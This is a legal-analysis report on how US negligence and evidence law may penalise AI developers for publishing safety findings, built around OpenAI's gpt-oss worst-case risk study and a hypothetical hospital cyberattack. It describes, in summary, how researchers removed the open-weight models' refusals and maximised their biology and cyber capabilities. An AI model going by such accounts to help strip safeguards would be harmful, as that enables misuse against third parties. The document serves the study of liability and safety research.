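# Liability for candid risk disclosure and its effect on publishing AI safety findings

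## The question and the legal ideas behind it

AI developers and outside researchers regularly publish evidence that a model's safeguards fail, or that users can remove them. Other developers, governments and the public learn about the risk this way. In the United States, a person injured when someone else misuses the model can also cite the publication in a lawsuit to show that the developer should have expected the injury. Some legal scholars expect this to make companies publish less or test less.

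OpenAI supplied a clear example on 5 August 2025, when it released two language models called gpt-oss and published a study of how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. Both models have open weights, which means that anyone can download, run and alter their parameters, and OpenAI cannot recall them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that developers of open-weight models had been reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about a copy that an attacker has altered. So the OpenAI team removed the larger model's safeguards so that it no longer refused harmful requests, and then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

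The altered model scored lower overall on OpenAI's internal tests than o3, an OpenAI model with unpublished weights that the company had already rated below "High" capability. In biology, OpenAI reserves "High" for models that give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Compared with other open-weight models of the time, gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. Wallace and colleagues write that these findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. They also report that an attacker could disable its refusals without making it less capable. OpenAI warned in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that once the weights were public, it could not add protections or revoke access.

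Suppose a stranger downloads gpt-oss, strips out the refusals and uses the altered copy to shut down a hospital's computers. A patient is seriously injured during the outage and sues OpenAI. The attack is hypothetical, but the study and the warning are real. The patient's lawyer can produce documents, written by OpenAI and dated the day of release, in which the company acknowledges that attackers could alter its model in this way. OpenAI's lawyer can use the same documents to show that the company looked for the danger and found it small.

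### What the patient has to prove

The patient's claim falls under tort law, the mostly judge-made law under which people sue those who wrongfully injure them. Each US state has its own version. The broadest tort claim is negligence, which has four elements: duty, breach, causation and harm. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan calls negligence the only sort of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

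Duty is the obligation to take reasonable care. Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm to others ordinarily owes them this duty, even without a contract. Giving a model away does not remove the duty. According to Choi's *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026), the assumption that open-source developers are automatically immune comes from a discredited theory that once protected charities.

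Breach means falling short of that care, either by doing something a reasonably careful person would not do or by failing to do something that person would do. A jury might ask whether a careful company would have released these weights at all, or would have tested them more thoroughly first.

Causation is harder to prove. The patient must show that the attacker used this particular model, which is difficult because the developer has no usage logs for a copy run on the attacker's own machine. The patient must also show that the careless part of OpenAI's conduct led to the harm. If OpenAI was careless because it tested too little, the patient must show that more testing would probably have prevented the attack, perhaps because OpenAI would have withheld the weights. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often accept weaker proof of causation from a plaintiff with strong proof of breach, so a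 damaging safety finding can help the patient prove both. Bodily injury and property damage qualify as harm, but purely financial or emotional loss qualifies only in narrow circumstances.

The patient could also bring a product liability claim, which requires a defect in the manufacture, design or warnings of something the company sold or distributed. Some courts judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, which is close to a negligence inquiry, while others ask whether the product was as safe as consumers expect. State courts have not settled whether software is a product, although a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot as one in 2025. Ramakrishnan also argues that a developer that releases open weights without a commercial motive has almost certainly not made the kind of commercial distribution that product liability requires. Negligence therefore matters most for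 the hospital case.

All of this involves foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected this kind of harm, even if nobody predicted the particular attacker or hospital. What the company knew is directly relevant. A company has actual knowledge of a risk when, for instance, its own staff have measured it. It has constructive knowledge when the law treats it as knowing about the risk because it should have known. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a Pennsylvania case that Ramakrishnan cites, the court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug with actual or constructive knowledge that the drug is too harmful for anyone to use.

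Constructive knowledge limits what a company can gain by refusing to look for risks, since the plaintiff can reply that any careful developer would have looked. Actual knowledge is still worse for a defendant, because a company that consciously disregards a known and substantial risk may have to pay punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim.

### When a stranger does the damage

OpenAI's most natural defence in the hospital case is that somebody else attacked the hospital. Lawyers call the attacker's act an intervening cause, and it can break the chain of causation between the developer's conduct and the injury. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) write in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that the modern trend is to treat misuse by a third party as breaking the chain only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. A candid safety publication acknowledges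 that serious misuse could happen, and they write that such acknowledgements by AI companies, together with expert warnings, will tend to support the conclusion that the misuse was foreseeable.

Foreseeable misuse does not always lead to liability. In cases outside AI, the outcome has depended heavily on the activity. In 2008 Florida's supreme court recognised that anyone who keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. But courts have held that car dealers need not check whether their customers have valid driving licences, even though any dealer can foresee that some buyers will drive badly. Judges have been reluctant to make ordinary businesses liable for whatever their customers later do. Nobody yet knows whether courts will treat releasing model weights more like keeping anthrax or more like selling cars.

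In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) expect the states to disagree about when a defendant is liable for negligently enabling someone else's harmful act. They write that most American courts will impose liability if the act was reasonably foreseeable. But they call foreseeability "a pliable concept", and some courts in practice require that the misuse was especially easy to foresee. Public debate about AI misuse, and the precautions that leading developers already take, make it easier to call misuse foreseeable. The novelty of many of the risks may make it harder, though this argument is somewhat weaker than it was in 2024, because by 2026 Ramakrishnan was listing cyberattacks on important public infrastructure among the harms that may already be occurring. Some courts may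 also reject such claims no matter how foreseeable the misuse was, as some have done in cases against gun makers.

The RAND authors advise developers to test for dangerous capabilities, install reasonably robust safeguards, and release models in ways that minimise the chance of others removing those safeguards. An open-weight developer can follow most of this advice but will struggle to make removal unlikely. Ramakrishnan writes that publishing the weights irreversibly gives the world all of the model's capabilities, including any that people later find ways to elicit, and that research into tamper-resistant safeguards has not yet succeeded. A developer that keeps the weights private can monitor for abuse and cut off the abuser's access.

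Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to say that developers should owe nothing for foreseeable misuse, but does not conclude that they should pay for every misuse. Open release has benefits, including safety research by outsiders who need the weights. Liability without regard to fault would also reach too far. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner goes on to rob a cryptocurrency wallet, and finds it implausible that the developer should pay merely for having released it. Ramakrishnan leaves open where to draw the line between no liability and liability for every misuse.

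Legislators could also write foreseeability into statute. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy organisation, has drafted a model product liability bill. It defines a "substantial alteration" of an AI model as a change by someone other than the developer that causes the harm and materially alters the model in a way the developer could not reasonably foresee at release or at its last update. A developer that had published a test of the same alteration could hardly claim that it was unforeseeable.

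### Why companies might publish less

The case for a chilling effect has three steps:

1. A published finding that safeguards fail helps to prove that the developer could foresee misuse.
2. Proof of foreseeability makes the developer likelier to lose in court, or to pay more to settle.
3. Companies that understand this will publish fewer such findings.

Ramakrishnan applies a version of this argument to testing as well as publication. Companies already have commercial reasons to avoid discovering that their products are dangerous, because bad news damages their reputations and attracts scrutiny, and lawsuits add another reason. A record of careful investigation lets a company argue that it was diligent, but it also gives plaintiffs possible evidence of causation and proof that the company knew of the risk. Makers of chemicals and cars face the same temptation, but regulators counter it by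 requiring tests and disclosure. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for AI, although California and New York now make frontier developers disclose their safety protocols. This gap matters more than usual because society relies so heavily on AI companies to identify the risks.

Ramakrishnan thinks abolishing the negligence standard would not solve this. Under strict liability, where the victim need not prove fault, evidence that the company knew of the danger could still lead to punitive damages. Legislatures could instead impose extra damages on a developer that injures someone after failing to investigate or disclose the danger. Ramakrishnan considers this option worth exploring but doubts that any change to liability rules would be enough. Ramakrishnan concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks and give independent parties the power to check that they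 do.

A single publication helps to prove foreseeability, but a plaintiff may have plenty of other proof. OpenAI's study, by Wallace and colleagues, cites work from 2023 onwards in which researchers removed the safeguards of open-weight models, so the company could hardly have called the possibility unforeseeable even if it had published nothing. The study adds evidence of actual knowledge and a measure of how much danger OpenAI expected. That measure may help the defence, because a jury could find that OpenAI foresaw the misuse, tested for it carefully and acted reasonably in going ahead. OpenAI has already argued along these lines, citing its published safety results in its answer to a 2025 lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

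In this report, a disclosure penalty is the extra liability a company can expect from publishing a finding, compared with a stated alternative. The penalty may be large compared with never running the test, but much smaller compared with running it and keeping the results private, because private results may still have to be handed over in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant documents. Whether any such penalty changes what companies do is an empirical question, and in at least one case, the gpt-oss study, a company published anyway.

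The main reply to the chilling argument is that a jury cannot decide a negligence case without learning what the company knew and what it did about it. Victims depend on the company for much of that evidence. Ramakrishnan describes an enormous gap in expertise between frontier developers and nearly everyone else, including academics, and warns that plaintiffs may struggle to find qualified experts willing to testify against the industry. If the law kept safety findings from the injured patient, the patient would lose some of the best evidence of a danger the developer had chosen to accept. Openness about testing can also raise the standard for other companies. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey note that courts look to industry practice when they judge reasonable care, so a test that careful developers publish and adopt can count against a rival that skipped it.

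This is a strong reply to anyone who would keep safety findings from juries altogether. It is a weaker reply to a company that has not yet run the test, because a rule based on what people could foresee may still favour companies that never looked for the risk.

### Who publishes the finding

When a developer publishes a safety finding, the finding is also evidence of what the developer knew. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues, outside researchers whom Ramakrishnan cites, showed that people could cheaply remove the safety training from Meta's open-weight model Llama 2. Their paper does not establish what Meta's staff knew, but a plaintiff could use it to argue that the staff should have known about the weakness. Because Meta released the model, the liability that the finding supports falls mainly on Meta. The researchers have other legal worries, such as whether a company will accuse them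 of breaking its terms of use.

Government bodies and contracted evaluators often test models with the developer's cooperation. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. Once a developer receives such results from an evaluator, it has actual knowledge of them, even if they are never published. Evaluators may be less free to publish than academics. Ramakrishnan observes that independent testing organisations rely on AI companies to voluntarily give them access to systems, so they have strong reasons not to annoy those companies.

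The gpt-oss study had a reviewer of this sort. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the study's methodology before release under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve METR's public account of the review. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR had asked for clear criteria for rating a model "High" and marked the request as urgent. It considers the request only partly met, because OpenAI said it had internal thresholds for biological and chemical risk but did not share them. METR says OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions. However, METR removed a reference to differences between the published study and an earlier draft after OpenAI, which treats the content of such drafts as confidential, asked it to. The injured patient's lawyer would want to see the earlier draft and could ask for it in discovery.

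## How a published finding is used to prove foreseeability

### From the complaint to discovery

The injured patient's lawsuit begins with a complaint, which sets out what OpenAI did and why it should be liable. The patient's lawyers cannot yet see OpenAI's files and must work from public material, so a published safety study is unusually valuable to them. In federal court, the complaint must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, a test the Supreme Court set in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009). A bare assertion that OpenAI "should have known" about the danger might fail. The patient can instead allege that OpenAI's own researchers removed the model's refusals, measured what the altered model could do and published the results on the day of release. That would probably be enough to meet the test on what OpenAI knew.

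OpenAI would probably respond with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the patient should lose even if every alleged fact is true. It could ask the judge to read the whole study, because a complaint that relies heavily on a document usually brings all of it into the case. The judge would then see that the altered model scored lower overall than o3. But judges are wary of settling factual disputes so early, so OpenAI would do better with legal arguments, such as that it had no duty to protect the patient from a stranger's crime. The study does not settle whether that duty exists, but it could help the patient in California and some other states, where judges consider foreseeability when they decide that question. There is little precedent because, as Ramakrishnan notes, courts have only started to rule on the first major batch of injury suits over general-purpose AI models.

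If the judge lets the case proceed, discovery begins, and the patient's lawyers can use the study to decide what to ask for. It names the people who ran the tests, so the lawyers know whom to question under oath. They can request the raw results and any experiments the authors left out. They would certainly ask about the METR recommendations that OpenAI did not report adopting.

OpenAI can object that a request costs too much or covers privileged documents (discussed in a later section). It can also ask the judge to keep sensitive material out of public view, including anything that would help someone else alter the model. It usually cannot refuse just because a document is confidential, and its nondisclosure agreement with METR would not by itself defeat a request. The documents it hands over may hurt OpenAI more than the study does, because companies edit papers carefully before publishing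 them, while employees rarely take the same care with messages to each other.

### Why hearsay rules rarely keep the study out

The patient can use the study at trial only if the rules of evidence allow it. The obvious obstacle is the rule against hearsay, which is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers as proof of what it says. Judges normally exclude hearsay because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made the statement.

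Under Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2), a company's own paper is not hearsay when an opposing party offers it against the company. The rule covers statements the company made, authorised or adopted, and statements by its employees about matters within their jobs, made while they worked there. The usual justification is that a company cannot reasonably object that it had no chance to cross-examine itself. A paper written to reassure the public qualifies as easily as one that admits a serious problem. Most states have a similar rule.

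The rule works in only one direction. The patient can offer the study against OpenAI to prove that attackers can disable the refusals, but OpenAI cannot rely on the same rule to prove that the danger was small. It has other ways to get that finding before the jury:

- It can call the researchers as witnesses, and the patient's lawyer can then cross-examine them.
- If the patient's lawyer reads out one passage, Rule 106 lets OpenAI insist that the jury also hear any other passage that fairness requires. Since 2023 OpenAI has been able to do this even when the other passage would be hearsay.
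- It can offer the study to show what its managers believed when they approved the release, which bears on whether they acted carefully even if the study was wrong.

Hearsay covers only statements offered for their truth, so a plaintiff can use a paper by people outside the company to show that the company had notice of a risk. For example, someone suing Meta could offer the 2023 paper by Gade and colleagues on removing the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 to show that a warning was available and Meta could have acted on it. The paper does not have to be right for that purpose, and the judge can tell the jurors to treat it only as evidence of notice.

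To prove that outsiders could in fact remove the safeguards, the plaintiff needs more than evidence of notice. An expert witness could rely partly on the paper to reach that conclusion. A hearsay exception also lets a lawyer read from a scholarly publication while questioning an expert, if someone establishes it as a reliable authority. A defendant might argue that a preprint no journal has reviewed does not qualify.

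A paper published after the attack could not have warned anyone beforehand, although it may describe tests that the company had already run. Safety fixes made after an injury fall under Rule 407, which a later section covers.

A defendant can also argue that a document would unfairly inflame the jury. Ford made a similar argument in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California Court of Appeal case about a Ford Pinto that caught fire after another car hit it from behind. The plaintiffs had shown the jury a film of a Ford crash test. Ford objected that the film was irrelevant and prejudicial because the fuel tank's filler neck had come off in the test but not in the accident. The court allowed the film as evidence that Ford knew about the defect, since bolt heads had punctured the tank in the same test. OpenAI could likewise point out that its researchers and the hospital's attacker altered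 the model in different ways, but a judge could still admit the study as evidence of what OpenAI knew.

### Papers that the company did not write

A manufacturer's claim that nobody at the company read an outside paper is a weak defense, largely because of *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), an asbestos case decided by the Fifth Circuit.

Clarence Borel installed insulation from 1936 to 1969 and developed asbestosis and mesothelioma, two diseases caused by asbestos dust. He sued the companies that had made the insulation for failing to warn him, and died before the trial. The manufacturers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers before about 1968. A federal appeals court, applying Texas law, upheld the verdict against them. It held manufacturers to "the knowledge and skill of an expert". An expert keeps up with the research, so the law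 presumes that a manufacturer knows the published findings in its field. The court also held that a manufacturer must test its own product and not wait for others to report a danger.

The plaintiff could prove foreseeability largely from the medical literature. One expert witness testified that "dozens and dozens" of articles on asbestos and its effects had appeared before 1935. A defence expert conceded that the danger of asbestosis was common knowledge in the 1930s.

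The manufacturers had one reassuring study, a 1945 examination of insulation workers in Navy shipyards that found three cases of asbestosis and concluded that the work was relatively safe. But 95 percent of those workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to twenty-five years or more to show. The researchers had also cautioned that high concentrations of dust would cause more disease, and had recommended ventilation and respirators. The court counted those cautions as further evidence that the danger was foreseeable. If an AI developer relies on a reassuring safety study, a plaintiff will probably cite the study's limitations section as evidence that the harm was foreseeable.

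If courts apply *Borel* to AI, a paper by a rival or an academic can count against a developer that never mentioned the problem. For example, OpenAI's study could become evidence against another company that later released a similar open-weight model without testing it. A company therefore gains less by staying silent about a weakness that others have already published. The effect is much smaller when only the company knows about the weakness.

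*Borel* was a product liability case, and courts might not treat freely released model weights as a product. Its reasoning should still apply, because the court said the duty to foresee dangers and warn of them matched the ordinary standard of care in negligence. The California Supreme Court also tied the duty to warn to knowledge in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), another asbestos case. Under that ruling, a plaintiff must show that the manufacturer knew or could have known of the risk, and the manufacturer may use the state of scientific knowledge at the time to show that it could not have known. A developer can therefore also use the literature in its defense, by pointing out that nobody had reported the weakness when it released the model.

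The *Borel* jury held six manufacturers liable but found none of them grossly negligent. Published research was enough to make them pay compensation, but punitive damages usually depend on actual knowledge. A company's own paper can help prove that knowledge, while an outsider's paper usually cannot unless someone at the company read it.

### What the study leaves unproved

After discovery, OpenAI can ask for summary judgment, which the judge grants if there is no genuine dispute about any important fact and the law entitles OpenAI to win. The study would make it hard for OpenAI to win on foreseeability, which judges usually leave to the jury when reasonable people could disagree. OpenAI would do better to focus on what the study does not prove.

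The first gap is breach. Courts often explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the injury (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or

B < P × L.

A safety study can provide evidence about the probability of harm (P) and perhaps the size of the loss (L). It provides little evidence about the burden of precaution (B), which in this case includes everything the public would lose if OpenAI kept the weights private.

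The study can even undercut one theory of breach, that OpenAI should have trained the model to refuse more firmly. If an attacker can remove refusals without making the model less capable, firmer refusals might not have stopped this attack. The patient would then have to argue that OpenAI should not have released the weights at all, a much bigger demand that a jury might reject.

The plaintiff would also have to prove causation, and the study cannot show that this attacker used gpt-oss or that the attack would have failed without it. OpenAI would point to other open-weight models the attacker could have used instead. Borel's lawyers had an easier task because his exposures to asbestos added up over time. The court let the jury find that each manufacturer had caused some of the injury, even though nobody could tell which manufacturer's asbestos had done which damage. A plaintiff suing over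 a single attack with a single model could not rely on that reasoning.

The study also does not prove that OpenAI expected this particular misuse, but only the general kind of harm must be foreseeable. The lawyers will fight over how to describe that kind. The patient will say that OpenAI foresaw cyberattacks. OpenAI will say that its researchers measured performance on hacking exercises and predicted nothing about hospitals. The patient probably has the stronger argument, because the study treated cybersecurity as one of the two most serious areas of misuse. The study would be far less useful to someone who lost money to a fake investment scheme written with the same model.

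### How the harm changes people's view of a warning

Jurors must decide what a reasonable company would have expected before the attack, but they already know the attack happened. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested how much such knowledge affects people's judgment. Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates listened to a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the bridge in winter and raise it if debris threatened to block the river. A flood would cost about $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 percent.

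The researchers randomly assigned the students to groups. Twenty-five heard the evidence in a planning hearing, set before any flood, and decided whether to hire the operator. The other 51 heard practically the same evidence in a trial, set after the city had declined to hire one and a flood had damaged a bakery. Six of the 25 students in the hearing (24 percent) would have hired the operator, while 29 of the 51 in the trial (57 percent) thought the city should have done so.

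For about half of the trial group, the judge on the recording also warned about hindsight and asked the students to imagine how events could have turned out differently. The warning made almost no difference, as 56 percent of the students who heard it held the city responsible, compared with 58 percent of the others.

Every group received a memorandum in which the city's own disaster commission warned that ice or debris under the bridge could cause a flood, and recommended that the city consider a winter operator. Most students who judged the precaution before the flood thought it was not worth the money, but most who judged it after the flood thought the city had been careless. The experiment does not show how much the memorandum affected these judgments, because nobody judged the case without it. The result still matters for safety publications because it suggests that a warning that looks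 like one consideration among many before a disaster can look decisive afterwards.

The experiment was small. Unlike real jurors, the students decided alone, and nobody told them that the plaintiff had the burden of proof. A hearing and a trial may also put people in different frames of mind. When Kamin and Rachlinski asked the students how strongly they agreed that the city should pay for flood damage, the groups' answers did not differ significantly.

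Later work suggests that the basic effect is real and affects professionals too. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment in which 84 German judges received a case either with or without its outcome. Hindsight biased their decisions about negligence, though none of them had more than eight years of trial experience. American judges may do better than jurors. In Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, a sample of state judges made fewer errors about risk than almost 500 people eligible for jury service.

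Most civil cases settle before trial, so lawyers and their clients, rather than jurors, usually estimate what a case is worth. If they expect jurors to judge in hindsight, a damaging paper can raise the settlement amount even if no juror sees it.

### Mock jurors and a company that measured its risk

In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi tested more directly whether people punish a company for studying a danger. He argued that juries treat a company's risk analysis as reckless in itself, even when the analysis is sound and the company has struck a reasonable balance between cost and safety. In the experiment, 489 people eligible for jury service read about a carmaker that could have prevented ten expected deaths by changing its electrical design, at a cost of $400 a vehicle, or $40 million in total. The company had decided against the change, and people had died.

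Different groups read different accounts of how the company had decided. In one, it had done no formal analysis and simply believed that any risk was not significant. In another, it had compared the cost with the value of the lives, using the $800,000 that courts had awarded each victim's family. In a third, it had used $3 million a life, the figure that federal car safety regulators then used. At either figure, the change cost more than the lives it would save were worth on paper. Viscusi later ran a second experiment, with 206 people and two further versions. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, brings the results together:

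| What the company did | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No formal analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
| An engineer's analysis that the company did not use | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an account of other safety improvements such studies had produced | 76% | $1 million |

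The analysis did not make people noticeably more likely to favour punitive damages, but it increased the amount they awarded. The share in favour had little room to rise, since it was already 85 percent for a company that had done no analysis. The size of the awards is harder to interpret. Viscusi suspects that people anchored on the value the company had placed on a life and felt they had to exceed it to get the company's attention. That would explain why awards were larger when the company used a higher value.

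The gpt-oss safety study measured what an altered model could do, and did not compare deaths with the cost of preventing them. If the price on a life caused most of the anger, the experiment provides little evidence about similar AI safety studies. The experiment also lacked a comparison company that was unaware of any risk, since the one it used had suspected some risk and dismissed it. Every participant was told that the courts had already made the company pay compensation, so the experiment did not test whether a risk analysis makes a finding of negligence more likely.

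In the last row of the table, people who heard that similar studies had led to better doors and stability controls were the least likely to favour punishment, and their median award was no higher than the median award against the company that had done no analysis. Viscusi's *Punitive Damages* also reports that awards depended on how the trial presented the economic analysis. A developer deciding how to publish may therefore do much better if it can show what it changed because of its tests than if it can only show that it ran them.

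Other scholars disagree about how much this research proves. MacCoun, in *The Costs and Benefits of Letting Juries Punish Corporations*, found Viscusi's main result unsurprising after the public outcry over Ford's calculations about the Pinto. The participants may well have remembered that outcry. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, criticised a related study by Reid Hastie and Viscusi and concluded that its evidence about hindsight did not justify changing the jury's role.

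Viscusi's participants also read short written accounts and did not deliberate, whereas real jurors watch witnesses and argue with each other. In *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, a review of a book reporting about twenty experiments with mock jurors and juries, Feigenson lists among the book's main findings that deliberation made punitive awards larger and more variable.

Jurors may also use evidence for purposes the law does not intend. According to *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials* (2021), mock jurors in one experiment let the severity of an injury influence whether they held the defendant liable. In another, they let the defendant's bad conduct influence the damages. So even if a judge admits a safety paper only to show notice, it may still affect how much the company pays.

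### What the Pinto documents showed

*Grimshaw* is a famous American case about a company that sold a product it knew was dangerous. In May 1972, a new Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe injuries. After a six-month trial, the jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge ordered a new trial unless Grimshaw accepted a reduction in punitive damages to $3.5 million. He accepted, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the result.

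Many people remember the case for the "Pinto memo", in which Ford compared the cost of a safer fuel system with the value of the lives it would save. Ford valued each death at $200,000 and put the cost of the change at $137.5 million, or $11 a vehicle, and the benefit at $49.6 million. The cost figures imply about 12.5 million vehicles, so the memo covered more than the Pinto. Viscusi explains that Ford prepared it in response to a proposed federal regulation and that it concerned fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions. Ford's staff wrote it in 1973, after the accident and well after Ford had designed the car. It could not show why Ford had put the tank where it did, or what Ford knew when it sold Gray the car. Viscusi writes that the plaintiffs' side still used it in court to portray Ford as callous.

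When the appeal court rejected Ford's complaints about the evidence, it discussed other documents that were much more relevant. Ford had crash-tested Pintos and prototypes before the accident, and in tests at about 21 miles an hour the fuel tank was punctured and leaked. Ford's engineers had identified several remedies, most of them costing less than $10 a car. A report to a management meeting in April 1971 recommended delaying one set of remedies until 1976 to save $20.9 million. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests, testified that top management had approved the car knowing about the danger and the cheap remedies.

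The plaintiffs proved that Ford knew of the same danger that hurt them and could have fixed it for a few dollars. A plaintiff suing over open weights may be able to use a published study to prove that the developer knew of the danger. Proving that the developer could have easily fixed it will be harder, because developers have no comparably cheap fix for safeguard removal.

Other car cases suggest that jurors give great weight to proof that a company knew of a danger. Viscusi describes a case against General Motors over a fatal truck fire, in which the jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages. A reporter who interviewed the jurors afterwards repeatedly heard them say of the company, "they knew". But Viscusi mostly discusses cases that ended in enormous awards, which would leave out cases where a company's analysis persuaded a jury or led to a cheap settlement. At least one defendant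 did succeed, when a Texas appeals court threw out a punitive award against Ford over a seatbelt part because federal regulators had found similar parts acceptable.

Ford kept its crash reports internal, which slowed the plaintiffs' work but did not save the company from liability. The plaintiffs' lawyers first met Copp, their main witness on what management knew, in January 1977, more than four years after the accident.

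## When silence costs a company less than publication

Ford crash-tested the Pinto and withheld the results. It could instead have published them, or sold the car without testing it. An AI developer that suspects a weakness in its safeguards has the same three choices: leave the weakness unstudied, study it and withhold the result, or study it and publish. Lawsuits can make publishing cost the developer more than leaving the weakness unstudied, but less than studying it and withholding the result.

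### What each choice costs

A company's expected liability is the average amount it would pay if it could run the same risk many times over. For a published finding, it is

h × D × p

where h is the chance that the weakness leads to an injury, D is the damages, and p is the chance that a court holds the company liable. If the company never studied the weakness, an injured person has no internal finding to cite and must rely on academic papers, rivals' reports and other outside knowledge. Call the chance of liability on that basis r. Not studying then costs h × D × r.

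The cost of withholding depends on what happens in discovery. Let d be the chance that the injured person's lawyers obtain the finding, and c the chance of liability if they do. Let m be the number by which the damages are multiplied because the company concealed what it knew, mainly through punitive damages. If the lawyers never obtain the finding, the company is in the same position as one that never looked. Withholding therefore costs

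h × D × [d × c × m + (1 − d) × r].

The figures in this example are invented because nobody has measured the real ones for AI. Suppose h is 2 percent and D is $500 million, so the average harm to victims is $10 million. Let p be 0.6, d 0.7, c 0.7, m 1.5 and r 0.4. Not studying then costs the company $4.0 million, and publishing costs $6.0 million. Withholding costs $8.55 million, which is $10 million × (0.7 × 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 0.4).

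On these figures, the disclosure penalty is $2.0 million when publishing is compared with not studying, but publishing saves the company $2.55 million compared with withholding. A company that cares only about liability should therefore avoid doing the study, though a company that already has a bad result should publish it.

The next table changes one figure at a time. Costs are in millions of dollars.

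| What changes | Not studying | Withholding | Publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 | 8.55 | 6.0 |
| Lawyers seldom obtain withheld findings (d = 0.2) | 4.0 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| Courts add nothing for concealment (m = 1) | 4.0 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| Others have already documented the weakness (r = 0.6) | 6.0 | 9.15 | 6.0 |
| Publishing makes injury less likely (h = 1.33%) | 4.0 | 8.55 | 4.0 |

Withholding a document becomes cheaper than publishing it once d, the probability that opposing lawyers find it, falls below about 0.31. A privilege for internal safety reviews would lower d, as would a habit of settling cases before discovery begins. Without extra damages for concealment, withholding costs almost the same as publishing even when the lawyers usually find the document.

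A developer no longer benefits from not knowing about a weakness once it is well known. This is more likely with open weights, because outsiders can test the model without asking its developer. A developer that keeps its weights private can restrict who tests the model and how, so some weaknesses may stay unknown for longer. The penalty for publishing, compared with not looking, should therefore be largest for a new finding about a closed model. However, the developer of a closed model can also act on the finding by repairing the safeguards for every user at once.

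Publishing becomes the cheapest choice if it cuts h below about 1.33 percent. It might do so by prompting hospitals to prepare or other developers to fix the same flaw. It could also increase h if attackers learn something useful from the paper. A modest reduction in h may be too small to make publishing worthwhile for the company. Suppose publication cuts h from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. The expected harm to victims falls from $10 million to $7.5 million, but the company's liability is $4.5 million, $500,000 more than if it had never looked.

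The calculation leaves out testing costs, legal fees, lost sales and damage to reputation. It also treats a 2 percent chance of losing $500 million as no worse than a certain loss of $10 million, which is unrealistic for a small company that the larger loss would bankrupt.

### Why a company might prefer not to look

Chemical makers faced this choice long before AI developers did. Wagner argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that American courts reward manufacturers for not testing. To win a lawsuit, a person who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical must produce research linking the two. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research, and plaintiffs and government programmes are unlikely to do it. A manufacturer can therefore usually avoid liability by running no tests. Testing may give plaintiffs the evidence they lack, and even an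 exemplary testing programme does not reliably protect the manufacturer from liability.

Wagner reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80 percent of the chemicals in commerce, and took this as confirmation that manufacturers were choosing ignorance. The figure fits that theory but does not show how much of the ignorance was due to lawsuits. Wagner wrote that markets and regulators were also failing to make companies test, so many chemicals might have gone untested under any liability rule.

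This account can be reconciled with *Borel*, the asbestos case in which the court said that a manufacturer must test its own product, because that duty is hard to enforce when nobody has done the research. The plaintiff must show what the missing tests would have found. In *Borel*, the plaintiff's lawyers could point to decades of medical articles.

Wagner also distinguished questions that companies could answer with reasonable research from questions that no practical experiment can answer. For example, showing with 95 percent confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one in a million animals would take six million rodents. Wagner objected that courts made plaintiffs bear the burden of both kinds of uncertainty. AI developers face both kinds too. A developer can find out whether attackers could strip the refusals from its model by trying to do so itself, as OpenAI did. No test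 will show whether somebody will use the altered model against a hospital in the next five years. It seems fair to hold a developer responsible for not knowing the answer to the first question, but much less fair for the second.

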